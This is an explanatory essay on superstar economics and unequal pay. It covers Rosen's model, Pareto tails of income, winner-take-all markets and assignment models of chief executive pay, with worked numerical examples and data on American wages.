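# Superstar economics, network effects and unequal pay under technological change

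## What concentrated pay is and how it is measured

Superstar economics is the study of markets in which a few people earn far more than others who do the same work almost as well. A plumber who is a tenth better than the next plumber in town can charge somewhat more, but she has only so many hours in a week and sells each one to a single household. A singer records a song once, and the recording reaches a million listeners for little more than it would cost to reach a thousand. Even a slight edge over the next singer is worth a great deal when a million people pay for it. Economists call this the superstar effect, in which differences in talent become much larger differences in pay because the most talented sellers serve larger markets, often at higher prices.

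The effect requires both joint consumption and imperfect substitution. Joint consumption means that one performance or product can serve many buyers at little extra cost. Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, gives the example of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Before the phonograph, the best singer in town might be the best a listener ever heard, but recordings let people anywhere hear Caruso. Imperfect substitution means that buyers do not accept a larger amount of lesser work as a full replacement for better work. Surgery meets only this second condition. Most people would pay well over ten per cent more for a surgeon who saves ten per cent more lives, an example that Schulze, in *Superstars*, takes from Sherwin Rosen, the economist whose 1981 model founded the field. But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, and so earns that premium on a few hundred operations a year,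 while a singer can earn it on millions of sales.

Suppose the singer earns $5 million a year from records and would otherwise earn $50,000 teaching music. The extra $4.95 million is rent, meaning pay above the amount needed to keep a person in an occupation.

Popularity can add to the gap. A network effect exists when a product, person or platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Fans, for example, like to talk about a singer with other fans. According to the economist Moshe Adler's theory, as summarised by Schulze, that is enough for a singer who starts out slightly better known to gain a growing lead over an equally talented rival.

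The core of the idea goes back to the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* went through eight editions between 1890 and 1920. Marshall observed that moderately good oil paintings had never been cheaper and first-rate ones had never been more expensive. He attributed the rise of the highest incomes to two causes. The general growth of wealth let rich clients bid up the fees of the best barristers, jockeys and painters, and "the development of new facilities for communication" let unusually able businessmen run undertakings over a far wider area than before. Singers benefited only from the first cause. A Mrs Billington was said to have earned £10,000 in a season at the start of the nineteenth century, and Marshall doubted that any later singer would earn much more while a human voice could reach only so many people. He nevertheless thought that middle-class incomes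 in England were growing faster than those of the rich, and that the great fortunes were exceptional.

### Pay for output and pay for rank

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook brought the subject to a general audience in 1995 with the book *The Winner-Take-All Society*. In winner-take-all markets, according to the Kirkus Reviews notice of the book, pay depends on performance relative to rivals, and most of it goes to the few who rank highest. Frank and Cook write in *Winner-Take-All Markets* that such markets have long been common in sport and entertainment. In the ordinary case of piecework, by contrast, a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns one per cent more than a colleague who assembles 100, according to their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*.

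If everyone in an occupation became ten per cent better at it, pieceworkers would all earn ten per cent more, at least until the price of their product fell. In a tennis tournament that awards prizes by finishing place, nobody's prize would change. The recording singer falls somewhere between, because better records may draw more spending on music in general, but her own sales still depend on how she compares with other singers. The superstar effect and pay by rank therefore overlap, but a market can have one with little of the other. For example, a $50 bonus for the faster half of a factory's staff rewards rank but barely concentrates pay. The distinction matters for policy because when pay depends on rank, effort spent on overtaking a rival partly cancels out the rival's effort. Frank and Cook base their argument that these markets waste resources on this effect.

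Frank and Cook's entry also shifts attention from the person to the position. In routine jobs, an employer can often replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, but two average quarterbacks or novelists are a poor replacement for a gifted one. The more a position amplifies what its holder does, the more a little extra talent is worth. In their account, pay by rank is not new, but the barriers that kept top performers out of distant markets have worn away. Their examples go well beyond entertainment. Once personal computers were common, a handful of software developers could replace thousands of tax accountants, whose work had until then been much like the plumber's.

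### What a skill premium leaves out

For a long time economists explained rising pay inequality mainly by skill-biased technical change, meaning technology that raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. The simplest model has two groups, say graduates and everyone else. Computers make graduates more useful, so employers want more of them, and the ratio of graduate to non-graduate pay rises unless the supply of graduates keeps pace. Marshall gave an example of supply outpacing demand. Copying documents once paid better than almost any manual labour, but he expected it to rank with unskilled work once everybody could write.

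A model like this produces only the ratio between two average wages. Nearly everyone in the top 1% of earners belongs to the skilled group, so the model gives them all the same percentage rise. *Wage inequality fell in 2023 amid a strong labor market*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, shows that American wages within the top 1% rose at very different rates. Between 1979 and 2023, average annual wages after inflation rose 354% for the top 0.1% of earners and 133% for the rest of the top 1%, compared with 78% for those between the 90th and 95th percentiles and 44% for the bottom 90%. In 1979 the top 0.1% earned about 2.5 times as much on average as the rest of the top 1%, and by 2023 about 4.9 times as much. One could make the model fit by splitting the skilled group into finer and finer skills, but those skills would not explain the differences in pay.

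These figures count stock options as wages, so pay at the very top moves with the stock market. Their timing also counts against theories that rely on streaming or smartphones, because the average wage of the top 0.1% was already $2.77 million in 2000, in 2023 dollars, and was $2.81 million in 2023. Most of the gap between the highest American wages and the rest opened before the large digital platforms existed.

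### The Pareto tail

Economists usually describe top incomes with a curve that Vilfredo Pareto found in European tax records in the 1890s. Above some minimum income c, the share of people who earn more than x is (c/x)^a. The Pareto exponent, a, determines how fast that share falls as x rises. At a = 2, a quarter of the people who earn more than x also earn more than 2x, and at a = 1.5 about 35% do. A lower exponent means more concentrated income. *Power Laws in Economics* (Gabaix, 2016) gives a typical range of 1.5 to 3 for income and around 1.5 for wealth.

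A few lines of algebra turn the exponent into a top share. Let p be the fraction of people at the top, so that p = 0.01 for the top 1%. Setting (c/x)^a equal to p gives the income at which the top group begins, c × p^(−1/a). On a Pareto curve with a above 1, the average income of everyone above a given level is always a/(a − 1) times that level. The top group's income, per head of the whole population, is then p × a/(a − 1) × c × p^(−1/a), while the average income of the whole population is a/(a − 1) × c. Dividing the one by the other leaves

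share of income going to the top p = p^(1 − 1/a),

which Toda and Wang (2019), in *Efficient Minimum Distance Estimation of Pareto Exponent from Top Income Shares*, reach by integrating over the curve.

| Exponent a | People still above an income level after it doubles | Average income above a level, as a multiple of that level | Share of income going to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.5 | about 5% |
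| 2 | 25% | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 3 | about 22% |
| 1.16 | 45% | 7.25 | about 53% |

An exponent of 1.16 is the one behind the "80/20 rule", since it gives the top fifth 80% of income.

The formula assumes that everybody's income follows the curve, but in practice only the upper tail comes close. Toda and Wang put the exponent for total US income at about 1.6 in 1985. With that exponent, the formula gives the top 1% about 18% of income, but their actual share was about 10%. Comparing two groups within the tail avoids this problem. If S(p) is the share of the top p and S(q) the share of a larger top group q, then S(p)/S(q) = (p/q)^(1 − 1/a). In the Economic Policy Institute's data for 2023, the top 0.1% received 4.4% of all wages and the top 1% received 12.4%. The ratio is about 0.355, which gives an exponent of about 1.8. The same calculation gives about 2.9 for 1979 and 1.7 for 2000.

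The exponent and the top share can move separately. Toda and Wang found that the exponent for US income fell from about 2.2 in 1975 to about 1.6 in 1985 and then stayed near 1.5, while the share of the top 1% rose from about 10% in 1985 to about 20%. They conclude that the later rise in inequality came from the rich pulling away from everyone else, while inequality among the rich changed little. De Vries and Toda (2020) explain in *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* that if every income in the top 1% doubled, the group's share would roughly double but the exponent would stay the same. The exponent is the more direct measure for superstar economics because the theory is about gaps between the best and the nearly best, and a top share can rise for reasons unrelated to those gaps.

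Published counts of earners are enough to estimate a Pareto exponent. The Social Security Administration's *Wage Statistics for 2022* covers 172 million American wage earners, of whom about 25.2 million received more than $100,000, about 230,000 more than $1 million, and 5,235 more than $10 million. Raising the threshold from $100,000 to $1 million cuts the number of people by a factor of 109, which gives an exponent of about 2.04. Raising it from $1 million to $10 million cuts the number by a factor of only 44, which gives an exponent of about 1.64. If the first exponent had held above $1 million, about 2,100 people would have earned more than $10 million. This is consistent with the finding in *Generalized Pareto Curves* (Blanchet, Fournier and Piketty, 2017) that income in general is more skewed toward the very top than a standard Pareto curve implies, especially in the United States.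 Because the exponent depends on the range of incomes used to estimate it, that range should be reported with it.

### Hourly pay, annual earnings and capital income

Writers on inequality often support a claim about one kind of income with figures on another. In the United States, figures on hourly pay come mostly from household surveys. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that the hourly wage at the 90th percentile rose 64% after inflation between 1979 and 2025, while the median rose 30%. The institute notes that the survey cannot measure very high wages accurately, so such data do not show what superstars earn.

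Annual earnings, which employers report to the government, include those of the very highest earners, but they depend on hours worked as well as hourly pay. About 17.7 million wage earners in the 2022 count received less than $5,000, while a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays about $15,000 a year. Most of them must have worked few hours or only part of the year. The gap in annual earnings can therefore widen because some people work more or less than before, even if hourly pay stays the same.

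Capital income, such as interest, dividends and rent, is typically more concentrated than labour income. De Vries and Toda estimated separate exponents for the two from household data for 52 countries between 1967 and 2018, using the highest 5% of incomes in each sample. The median exponent was 1.46 for capital income and 3.35 for labour income, and the two were almost uncorrelated across countries and years. At high enough incomes, the more concentrated kind makes up most of the total, so de Vries and Toda argue that exponents estimated from total income really describe capital income. Their argument also applies to the figure of 1.5 for the United States, which is therefore weak evidence about pay. Their own labour figure probably understates how concentrated pay is at the very top, because most of their data also come from surveys. The payroll records give American wages an exponent well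 below 2.

Wages can become less concentrated while total income becomes more concentrated. Between 2019 and 2024, wages grew faster for the bottom 90% of American households than for the top 10%, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*, published in June 2026. The top 10% still increased its share of personal income, matching the highest level since the series began in 2000, because its interest and dividends grew by nearly 4% a year and its private business income by 2.7%.

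Income is not always easy to sort into these categories. The database behind de Vries and Toda's estimates counts the profits of the self-employed as labour income and royalties as capital income, so a singer who lives on royalties is classed as an owner of capital. The Social Security figures include neither self-employed profits nor royalties, because they cover only what employers report as wages.

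## How talent and market size combine to produce very high pay

Rosen's 1981 article, *The Economics of Superstars*, starts from the gap in pay between the best performers and the nearly best, which he saw in fields as different as comedy and classical music. As Clement notes, the standard theory of competition could not explain this gap. It treats all sellers' products as virtually identical, so it gives no reason why one seller should get more of the market than another. Rosen solved this by letting each seller's market grow with her talent. Economists, for example in *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), now group his model with assignment models, in which the best workers end up with the largest markets or employers.

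### Buyers trade quantity against quality

Buyers in the model care about quantity multiplied by quality. Someone who attends n concerts of quality z gets nz units of music, so she values ten concerts of quality 6 as much as six concerts of quality 10. Each concert costs her the ticket price, p, plus an extra cost, s, which is mainly the value of her time and is the same for good and bad concerts. A unit of music therefore costs her (p + s)/z.

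When every buyer has the same s, this full cost must be equal for all sellers who have any customers, because buyers would desert anyone dearer. Call the common figure v. The ticket price is then

p = vz − s.

Suppose an evening costs a listener $20 in time and v is $1. A concert of quality 100 then sells for $80 and one of quality 110 for $90. The second concert is 10% better but 12.5% more expensive, because a listener who goes to better concerts needs fewer evenings. Schulze explains that Rosen used this fixed time cost per evening to build imperfect substitution into the model. Price still rises in a straight line, by $1 for each point of quality. So if earnings curve steeply upward as quality rises, the number of tickets sold must account for most of the curve.

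A seller of talent q chooses the market size, m, that leaves her with the most money at the going v. A larger market may raise her costs or lower the quality that each buyer receives. A higher v makes sellers offer more and buyers want less, so v settles where the two amounts are equal. Rosen considered three cases, in which rising costs, crowding, or only competition from other sellers stops a seller from serving everybody.

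### What limits a seller's market

A portrait painter faces rising costs. Her work is as good for the twentieth client as for the first, but each further portrait takes more out of her than the last. To keep the algebra short, set s to zero, so that her price is vq. If m portraits cost her cm²/2 in effort and materials, the last one costs cm, and she stops when that equals the price. Her market is therefore m = vq/c, and after costs she keeps

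earnings = v²q²/(2c).

Earnings grow with the square of talent. A painter who is twice as good charges twice as much per portrait and paints twice as many, and so earns four times as much. One who is 5% better earns about 10% more.

A live performer faces crowding instead. Extra listeners cost her almost nothing, but they sit further from the stage, and Rosen remarked that a hall of moderate size is a better place for a concert than Yankee Stadium. A simple formula that leads to his result is

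z = q − (m/q)^b,

where the second term is the quality lost to crowding. The parameter b governs how fast that loss grows. At b = 1, doubling the audience doubles the loss, while at b = 0.1 it adds only 7%. The performer's revenue is vmz, and it peaks where (m/q)^b = q/(1 + b). Solving for m shows that her market size grows as q^(1+1/b). The quality she delivers at that size, and hence her price, is proportional to q. Multiplying price by market size gives earnings that grow as q^(2+1/b). At b = 1, then, a performer who is twice as talented has four times the audience and eight times the earnings.

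| b | Growth in quality loss when the audience doubles | Extra audience from a 5% talent advantage | Extra earnings from a 5% talent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 16% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 28% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 71% | 80% |

The better performer's tickets cost only 5% more in every row, and the rest of the extra pay comes from a larger audience. The same advantage brings five times as much extra pay at b = 0.1 as at b = 1, so the size of the superstar effect depends heavily on how freely the work scales. Part of the result comes from dividing m by q, which assumes that a crowd of a given size spoils a better performer's show less than a weaker one's. Without that assumption, a 5% advantage would bring only 10% more pay at b = 1 and 71% more at b = 0.1, but scale would matter just as much.

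A recording singer has neither problem. Copies cost nothing and the millionth listener hears what the first one heard, so the best singer could serve all N listeners. This is pure joint consumption, and only the next-best singer limits what the star can charge. Suppose the star has talent 105, the rival has talent 100, and listening costs each buyer $20 in time. The rival would rather sell cheaply than sell nothing, and can cut the price all the way to zero. Listeners could then have 100 units of quality for $20 of their time, which puts v at $0.20. To keep her customers the star must match that figure, so she can charge 0.20 × 105 − 20, or $1. In general, if each listener buys one copy,

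earnings = N × v × (q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ is the star's talent and q₂ the rival's. With a million listeners she earns $1 million and the rival earns nothing. If the rival's talent were 104, the star would earn about $192,000, and if the two were equally good she would earn nothing either.

### How large the talent gap has to be

That last result makes it hard to explain great fortunes by small differences in talent. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) describes two extreme cases. If several singers share the top level of talent, one of them will serve the whole market, because it is wasteful to pay the fixed cost of a recording several times. But competition from her equals keeps her earnings down to the lowest wage any of them could get in another job. If instead one singer is far better than the rest, she is a monopolist and may well prefer a high price and a small audience, unless demand is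 so elastic that a low price brings in far more buyers. On Adler's reading, a star who is both extremely popular and extremely rich must be better than the rest by just the right amount.

The range between Adler's extremes is wider than "just the right amount" suggests, because the value of an advantage in talent is multiplied by the number of buyers. An advantage worth one cent a copy brings in $1 million on 100 million copies. But buyers have to notice the advantage. Rosen began with audiences who could barely tell the best from the next best, and in the case of pure joint consumption the star can charge only what the difference is worth to them, which is nothing if they cannot hear it.

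The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot illustrated the point with an example, which Adler retells with two artists and two buyers. Each buyer would pay $1 for artist A's work and $2 for artist B's. While each artist can serve only one buyer, A earns $1 and B earns $2. Once copying is free, each artist can serve both buyers. If B charges $1.50, A can win both buyers by charging $0.25, because each gains $0.75 by buying from A and only $0.50 by buying from B. Competition pushes B's price down to $1, so B sells to both buyers but still earns $2, while A earns nothing.

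The example proves that talent differences and free copying do not guarantee the star a higher income. They could still raise it in most cases, because the result depends on there being only two buyers. With a hundred buyers, B would still earn $2 before copying, when she could serve only one of them, and $100 afterwards. Borghans and Groot concluded that something else must keep audiences loyal to the star when a rival is cheap enough to make up for being worse. They suggested that audiences want to watch the best, while Adler attributes the loyalty to popularity itself.

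### What happens when serving a large market gets cheaper

Suppose a new technology halves c, the cost parameter, for every painter. At the old v, each painter would want to double her output, but buyers will take more only if v falls. How far v falls depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage increase in the quantity buyers want when the price drops by 1%. Supply is proportional to v/c and demand to v^(−e). Setting them equal makes v proportional to c^(1/(1+e)) and total spending proportional to c^((1−e)/(1+e)).

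With an elasticity of 2, halving c lowers v by 21% and raises the quantity sold by 59%, so spending rises by 26%. With an elasticity of 0.5, v falls by 37% and the quantity rises by only 26%, so spending falls by 21%. Every painter's earnings change by the same percentage as total spending, so the ratio between the best painter's pay and a lesser painter's stays the same. A lower c can therefore reduce even the best painter's earnings if buyers have little use for more paintings.

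The ratio widens when technology makes it easier for one person's work to serve a large market, which in the crowding case means a lower b. It also widens when buyers have a fixed time cost. Take two painters with talents of 100 and 80 and a time cost of $20 per purchase. At v = $0.50 they charge $30 and $20, and since earnings grow with the square of the price, the better one earns 2.25 times as much. If cheaper scale lowers v to $0.30, they charge $10 and $4, and the better one earns 6.25 times as much. At $0.25 the weaker painter would have to charge nothing, so she leaves the market. The better painter gains relative to her rival, but whether she earns more than before depends on elasticity.

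Clement summarises a model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine that produces a similar outcome under perfect competition. At first, cheaper copying raises the pay of all performers at the same rate. Further improvements crowd out the least efficient, and eventually the best performer has the entire market. In this model, rising pay for ordinary performers in a technology's early years does not rule out a superstar effect later.

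### Whether both conditions are necessary

If the superstar effect means only that earnings rise faster than talent, it requires neither joint consumption nor imperfect substitution, though accounts of it usually list both as requirements. With s at zero, the painter's clients regard two portraits of quality 50 as a full replacement for one of quality 100, and she cannot copy her work, yet her earnings grow with the square of her talent. *Substitution and Superstars* (Perri, 2014) makes the point about substitution directly. In Rosen's model, total earnings rise faster than talent because better sellers sell more, but the model gives no reason for the price of each unit to rise faster than talent too.

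In some occupations, serving more customers can hardly explain the whole rise in top pay. According to figures that Perri takes from Frank and Cook, the earnings of the best-paid American dentists tripled after inflation between 1979 and 1989, while average dental earnings barely rose. Dentists treat one patient at a time, so the best-paid could hardly have tripled the number of patients they saw.

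Perri supplies the missing reason with a model of work that either succeeds or fails. A client can hire a star, who succeeds with probability P, or a team of lesser workers, each of whom succeeds with probability p. The team succeeds if any member does. A team of n fails with probability (1 − p)^n, so it matches the star when

n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p).

If n colleagues together are as likely to succeed as the star, the client will pay the whole team what he would pay the star, and each member gets 1/n of that. If the star succeeds 90% of the time and a colleague 80%, n is 1.43, so the star earns 43% more while being 12.5% more likely to succeed. A colleague who succeeds 60% of the time earns 40% of the star's pay, and one who succeeds half the time earns 30%. The gaps are wide because a second worker is useful only when the first one fails, so each added worker raises the chance of success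 by less than the one before.

In this model, larger stakes, such as bigger lawsuits, raise everyone's pay by the same percentage, so the star gains more dollars than the others. When the star's success rate improves, the others' pay usually falls because it takes more of them to match her. When she succeeds 90% of the time, their pay rises only if hers rises by more than 3.91% for each 1% improvement in her success rate.

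The formula relies on the assumption that team members fail independently. That assumption suits legal research, where several people can each look for the winning argument. The economist Kevin Murphy had argued that a thousand storefront lawyers could never replace one star because they would get in each other's way in court, and Perri replies that firms often have several lawyers prepare a case. The assumption fits surgery less well, because a second surgeon cannot start afresh on a patient the first has harmed. A team of weaker surgeons is then worth less than the formula implies, and the premium on the best surgeon would probably be higher.

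Joint consumption is not necessary either. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) describes a market in which buyers treat different qualities as perfect substitutes and every seller's costs rise with output, much as the painter's do. Earnings still rise at an increasing rate with quality, provided that costs rise less than proportionally with quality. In the paper's first numerical example, five stars are each five times as good as any of the 75 ordinary sellers. Each star sells five times as much at five times the price, so her revenue is 25 times an ordinary seller's. The stars are about 6% of sellers and take 62.5% of revenue.

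Perri compares this with Alan Krueger's data on American concerts, where the top 5% of artists took 62% of revenue in 1982 and 84% in 2003. Perri chose round numbers for his example, so its match with the 1982 figure does not test the model. The example does show that revenue can become this concentrated in a market where nobody copies anything. Krueger attributed the later increase to changes in how artists priced their tickets, and doubted that playing a song live had become much easier.

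With joint consumption, small talent gaps can produce large pay gaps. Perri's stars had to be five times as good as the others to earn 25 times as much, but in the crowding case with b = 0.1, a talent advantage of 31% would be enough. Stars can also have a larger share of the market. When Perri changes the example to four stars who are six times as good, they sell about 30% of the market's output. He reports that in American fiction, where printers can copy the work cheaply, four novelists accounted for 70% of sales in 1994.

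### Prices when buyers differ

All of this assumes that every buyer has the same time cost. Rosen conjectured that if buyers differed, prices would curve upward with quality and so strengthen the effect. For example, three grades of concert, of quality 1, 2 and 3, might be priced at $5, $20 and $40. Each buyer looks for the lowest full cost per unit of quality. Those whose evening is worth less than $10 choose the cheapest concert, those whose evening is worth more than $20 choose the best, and the rest choose the middle one. The steps in price are $15 and then $20, so the curve bends upward. If the middle price were $25 instead, the steps would be $20 and then $15. Nobody would choose the middle concert, whatever their time was worth, and its performers would have to cut their price until the curve bent upward again.

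In *Prices for superstars can flatten out*, Champarnaud (2011) offers a proof that the conjecture is false. At the quality a buyer chooses, the extra price of one more unit of quality must equal the full cost per unit, (p + s)/z. This condition can hold on a price curve that flattens as well as on one that steepens. He argues that on a flattening curve, connoisseurs choose the most talented artists, because they need less time to appreciate each work and mind steep price rises more. Connoisseurs are few, so prices level off at the top. In his worked example, buyers and sellers are spread evenly and the price curve flattens. He also points to real markets, such as the one for engravings, which Picasso, Dalí and Miró sold to collectors at low prices for artists of their fame.

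The proof does not hold for Rosen's model. Champarnaud checks whether a buyer could gain by changing quality while keeping the number of purchases fixed, but Rosen's buyers can change both. On a flattening curve, the grade that satisfies Champarnaud's condition is the one where a unit of quality costs the most, like the $25 concert. The buyer would gain by choosing a cheaper or better artist and changing the number of purchases. The same problem occurs in his worked example, where buyers spend a fixed tenth of their resources on art, so they gain whenever a unit of quality gets cheaper.

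His conclusion can be right where buyers cannot adjust the quantity. Someone getting divorced, for example, needs only one lawyer. Suppose three grades of lawyer are worth $30,000, $60,000 and $70,000 to her and charge $5,000, $25,000 and $40,000. The middle grade gives her the largest net gain, $35,000, even though the second step up in grade adds less to the price than the first. Rosen's conjecture therefore looks sound for concerts and records, which people can buy in larger or smaller numbers, but unreliable for services they buy one at a time. The main result does not depend on the conjecture, because earnings curve upward even when prices rise in a straight line.

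### The difficulty of measuring talent

Few researchers have tested the link between talent and market size directly, because doing so requires a measure of talent that does not depend on success. *Superstardom in Popular Music* (Hamlen, 1991) compared the record sales of 115 singers with a measure of vocal depth and richness taken from the technical literature on the voice. Singers with better voices sold more records, but the elasticity was below 1, meaning that a voice 10% better by this measure went with less than 10% more sales. Taken at face value, this result contradicts Rosen's model, in which the market grows at least in proportion to talent. The elasticity in that model is 1 for the painter and 1 + 1/b for the live performer.

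Hamlen's study is good evidence that buyers of pop records respond to vocal quality, but weak evidence against the superstar effect. Schulze objects that charm, lyrics and stage shows also sell records, and that Bob Dylan did not succeed through a harmonious voice. A measure that captures only part of talent, or captures it imprecisely, tends to understate how strongly sales respond to talent as a whole. Hamlen's units also differ from Rosen's. Rosen's q is talent as buyers value it, and a voice with 10% more harmonic content may not be worth 10% more to a listener. If it is worth only 2% more, an elasticity of 0.5 on Hamlen's scale becomes 2.5 on Rosen's.

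In a second paper, from 1994, Hamlen found that voice quality mattered less for albums than for singles. Album buyers seemed to rely on a singer's earlier hits as a sign of quality. Rosen had assumed that buyers know how good each seller is. Glenn MacDonald's 1988 model drops that assumption by defining talent as the chance of giving a good performance. Newcomers play to small audiences at low prices because nobody knows their chances. Those who get bad reviews quit, and those who get good ones can charge more and fill larger halls because their audiences run less risk of a bad evening. Part of a star's premium is therefore payment for this lower risk, and two equally talented performers can earn very different amounts at different stages of their careers.

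Schulze adds that the model of pure joint consumption predicts far too few stars. If everyone agreed on who was best, a handful of bands would supply all the world's rock music. But people differ in taste and like variety, so the market divides into many smaller ones, each with its own leaders. This also makes it hard to identify "the next-best rival" and therefore to measure the talent gap on which a star's earnings depend. Talent is easier to measure in sport, where performance is recorded in goals and milliseconds. For entertainers, the more promising approach is to study how pay changes when the market suddenly grows, as it did when local television arrived, without measuring talent.

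## How employers competing for scarce talent set its pay

A singer can sell the same recording to a million listeners, but a chief executive usually works for one company at a time. Her talent can still have a very large effect, because her decisions affect everything the company owns. Raising a company's value by 0.1% adds $1 million at a company worth $1 billion and $100 million at one worth $100 billion, so the larger company can outbid the smaller one for her.

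Economists analyse this bidding with assignment models, which match workers of different talent with employers of different size and derive pay from the match. In 2008, Terviö's *The Difference That CEOs Make* and Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* applied these models to chief executives. Both papers assume that executive pay is set in a competitive market where companies hire whoever is worth most to them, which critics of executive pay dispute.

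### Outbidding the next company down

Suppose three companies are worth $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion, and each must hire one of three available managers as chief executive. Compared with the third-best manager, the second-best would make any company 0.02% more valuable and the best 0.03% more valuable. If the best manager runs the largest company and the second-best runs the next largest, together they add $13 million. If they swap, they add only $12 million. Each step up in talent is worth most to the largest company, so it bids highest and gets the best manager.

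Each manager's pay then depends on the pay of the manager ranked just below. Suppose the third-best manager earns $1 million, the amount she could earn in another job. The $10 billion company would gain $2 million by replacing her with the second-best manager, so the $20 billion company must pay the second-best at least $3 million to keep her. The $20 billion company would gain $2 million by moving up to the best manager, so the largest company must pay the best at least $5 million. At these minimum salaries, the best manager earns two-thirds more than the second-best, although she would make a company only 0.01% more valuable.

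These bids set only a minimum for pay. The best manager is worth $3 million more than the second-best to the largest company, so she could bargain for part of the difference. When there are thousands of companies of nearly every size, the next bidder down is almost as large as her employer, which leaves almost nothing to bargain over. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides on Terviö's version of the model, points out that pay at each rank depends only on the companies and managers further down. If the largest company in the example doubled in size, its manager's minimum pay would still be $5 million, because the next company's offer would not change.

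### The pay formula

Gabaix and Landier turn this argument into a formula. Rank companies from the largest, n = 1, downwards, and rank managers in the same way. A manager of talent T adds C × S × T to a company worth S, where C measures how much talent matters. A company is content with its manager only if the next one up would cost at least as much extra as she would add. When the ranks are closely spaced, this means that

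difference in pay between neighbouring ranks = C × S(n) × difference in talent.

To add up these differences, Gabaix and Landier need one curve for company size and another for talent. Company sizes are easy to observe and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth-largest company has size S(n) = A/n, where A is the size of the largest. The second-largest is therefore half as large as the largest. Nobody can measure the difference in talent between the tenth-best manager and the eleventh, so they rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions. For nearly all standard distributions, the differences between neighbours near the top are approximately B × n^(β−1), where B and β are constants. They set β at 2/3 because pay then rises with company size about as fast as it does in the data.

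The difference in pay at rank n is now ABC × n^(−4/3). Adding up all the differences from rank n to the bottom of a long list gives about 3ABC × n^(−1/3). Since n = A/S under Zipf's law, company size can take the place of rank. The last step is to choose a reference firm, the 250th-largest, whose size stands for the general demand for managers. The result is

pay = D × (size of reference firm)^(2/3) × (size of own firm)^(1/3),

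where D is a constant. In the general version the exponents are β/α and γ − β/α. Here α describes how fast company size falls with rank, and γ describes how strongly a manager's effect grows with the size of her company. The calibration sets both to 1.

The reference firm was worth $25 billion in 2003, and the median pay of the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million in 2004, both in 2000 dollars. If the reference firm's chief executive earned that median, the formula gives the following.

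| Own firm | Reference firm | Chief executive's pay |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $25 billion | $8.3 million |
| $150 billion | $25 billion | $15.2 million |
| $25 billion | $150 billion | $27.5 million |
| $150 billion | $150 billion | $50.0 million |

A company that grows sixfold while the others stay the same size pays its chief executive only 1.8 times as much as before. If all companies grow sixfold, pay also rises sixfold. A company that stays the same size while the others grow sixfold must pay 3.3 times as much, and it gets a less talented chief executive because it has dropped in the size ranking.

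Gabaix and Landier checked the formula against the 1,000 largest American companies between 1992 and 2004. A company that was 1% larger paid about 0.37% more, and a 1% increase in the size of the reference firm was associated with about 0.72% more pay at every company. They chose β to fit estimates of how pay varies with a company's own size, so the first figure is a weaker test of the formula than the sum of the two. If a manager's effect is proportional to company size, the two figures must add up to 1. They add up to 1.09, which is statistically consistent with 1.

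The formula fits less well across countries. It implies that a chief executive's pay at a company of a given size rises with the size of the country's other companies, with an exponent of about 0.67. In pay data for 17 countries, the exponent was 0.38. Gabaix and Landier call these data merely indicative and name Japan as a country the model may not fit at all, because company values there soared in the 1980s with no sign of a similar rise in executive pay.

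### How small the talent gap appears to be

The formula can also be used to estimate differences in talent from pay. According to the calibration, if the 250th-largest company could have had the best chief executive in the country for a year at no extra cost, its value would have risen by 0.016%, or about $4 million. The best chief executive nevertheless earns 6.3 times (the cube root of 250) as much as the 250th. A simpler argument gives a similar result without using the formula. If a company worth $25 billion chooses not to hire a manager who would cost $25 million more, its board must expect her to add less than 0.1% to its value.

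Terviö estimated talent differences directly from the joint distribution of pay and market value, and likewise concluded that they are small and that pay varies mostly because companies differ. Small differences can still add up across companies. According to Gabaix and Landier, an earlier version of the paper used 1999 data to estimate that the 500th-largest company would have gained only about $10 million from having the best manager instead of the 1,000th-best. But if all of the top 1,000 managers had been only as good as the 1,000th-best, the total loss would have been $25 billion to $37 billion, several times the $5 billion that the 1,000 chief executives earned.

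These estimates reflect the market's beliefs about managers' ability, which are based on noisy signs such as past results. True differences in ability are probably larger. The sixfold pay gap also comes from the fitted curve. Under an exact Zipf's law, the largest company would have been worth 250 × $25 billion, or $6.25 trillion, far more than any company at the time. More importantly, the calculation assumes that boards pay a manager no more than the value they expect her to add, so it cannot be used as evidence that they do.

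### The rise in pay since 1980

Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest American companies, counting both shares and debt, rose sixfold after inflation, and chief executives' pay also rose about sixfold. The formula predicts this without any change in how boards behave or how talented managers are, so Gabaix and Landier argue that growth in company size can account for the whole increase in pay.

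The match depends on measuring size by market value. The same companies' earnings rose only 2.5-fold, and the rest of the growth in value came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. Market value is the right measure if a chief executive's decisions affect profits permanently. If they affect only the current year's profits, earnings are the right measure, and the model explains only a 2.5-fold rise in pay, not a sixfold one. Gabaix and Landier preferred market value because it predicted pay better than earnings or sales did among the 1,000 best-paid chief executives. But when Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat repeated the comparison in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (2013), for the 1,000 largest companies with data up to 2011, the three measures predicted pay about equally well.

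They also argue that the model works even if share prices are inaccurate. If shareholders think a company is worth twice its true value, they will also think a good manager can add twice as much to it as the manager really can. This defends the model as a description of pay, but weakens the claim that the rise in pay was efficient.

### The decades when companies grew and pay did not

The most serious evidence against the model comes from executive pay before 1980. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, collected data on the pay of the three highest-paid officers at 101 large American companies from 1936 to 2005, mostly by hand from company filings. In 2000 dollars, median pay fell from about $0.9 million to $0.75 million over the first fifteen years. It grew by only 0.8% a year between 1950 and 1975, even though the stock market rose considerably in the 1950s and 1960s. Rapid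 growth began in the mid-1970s.

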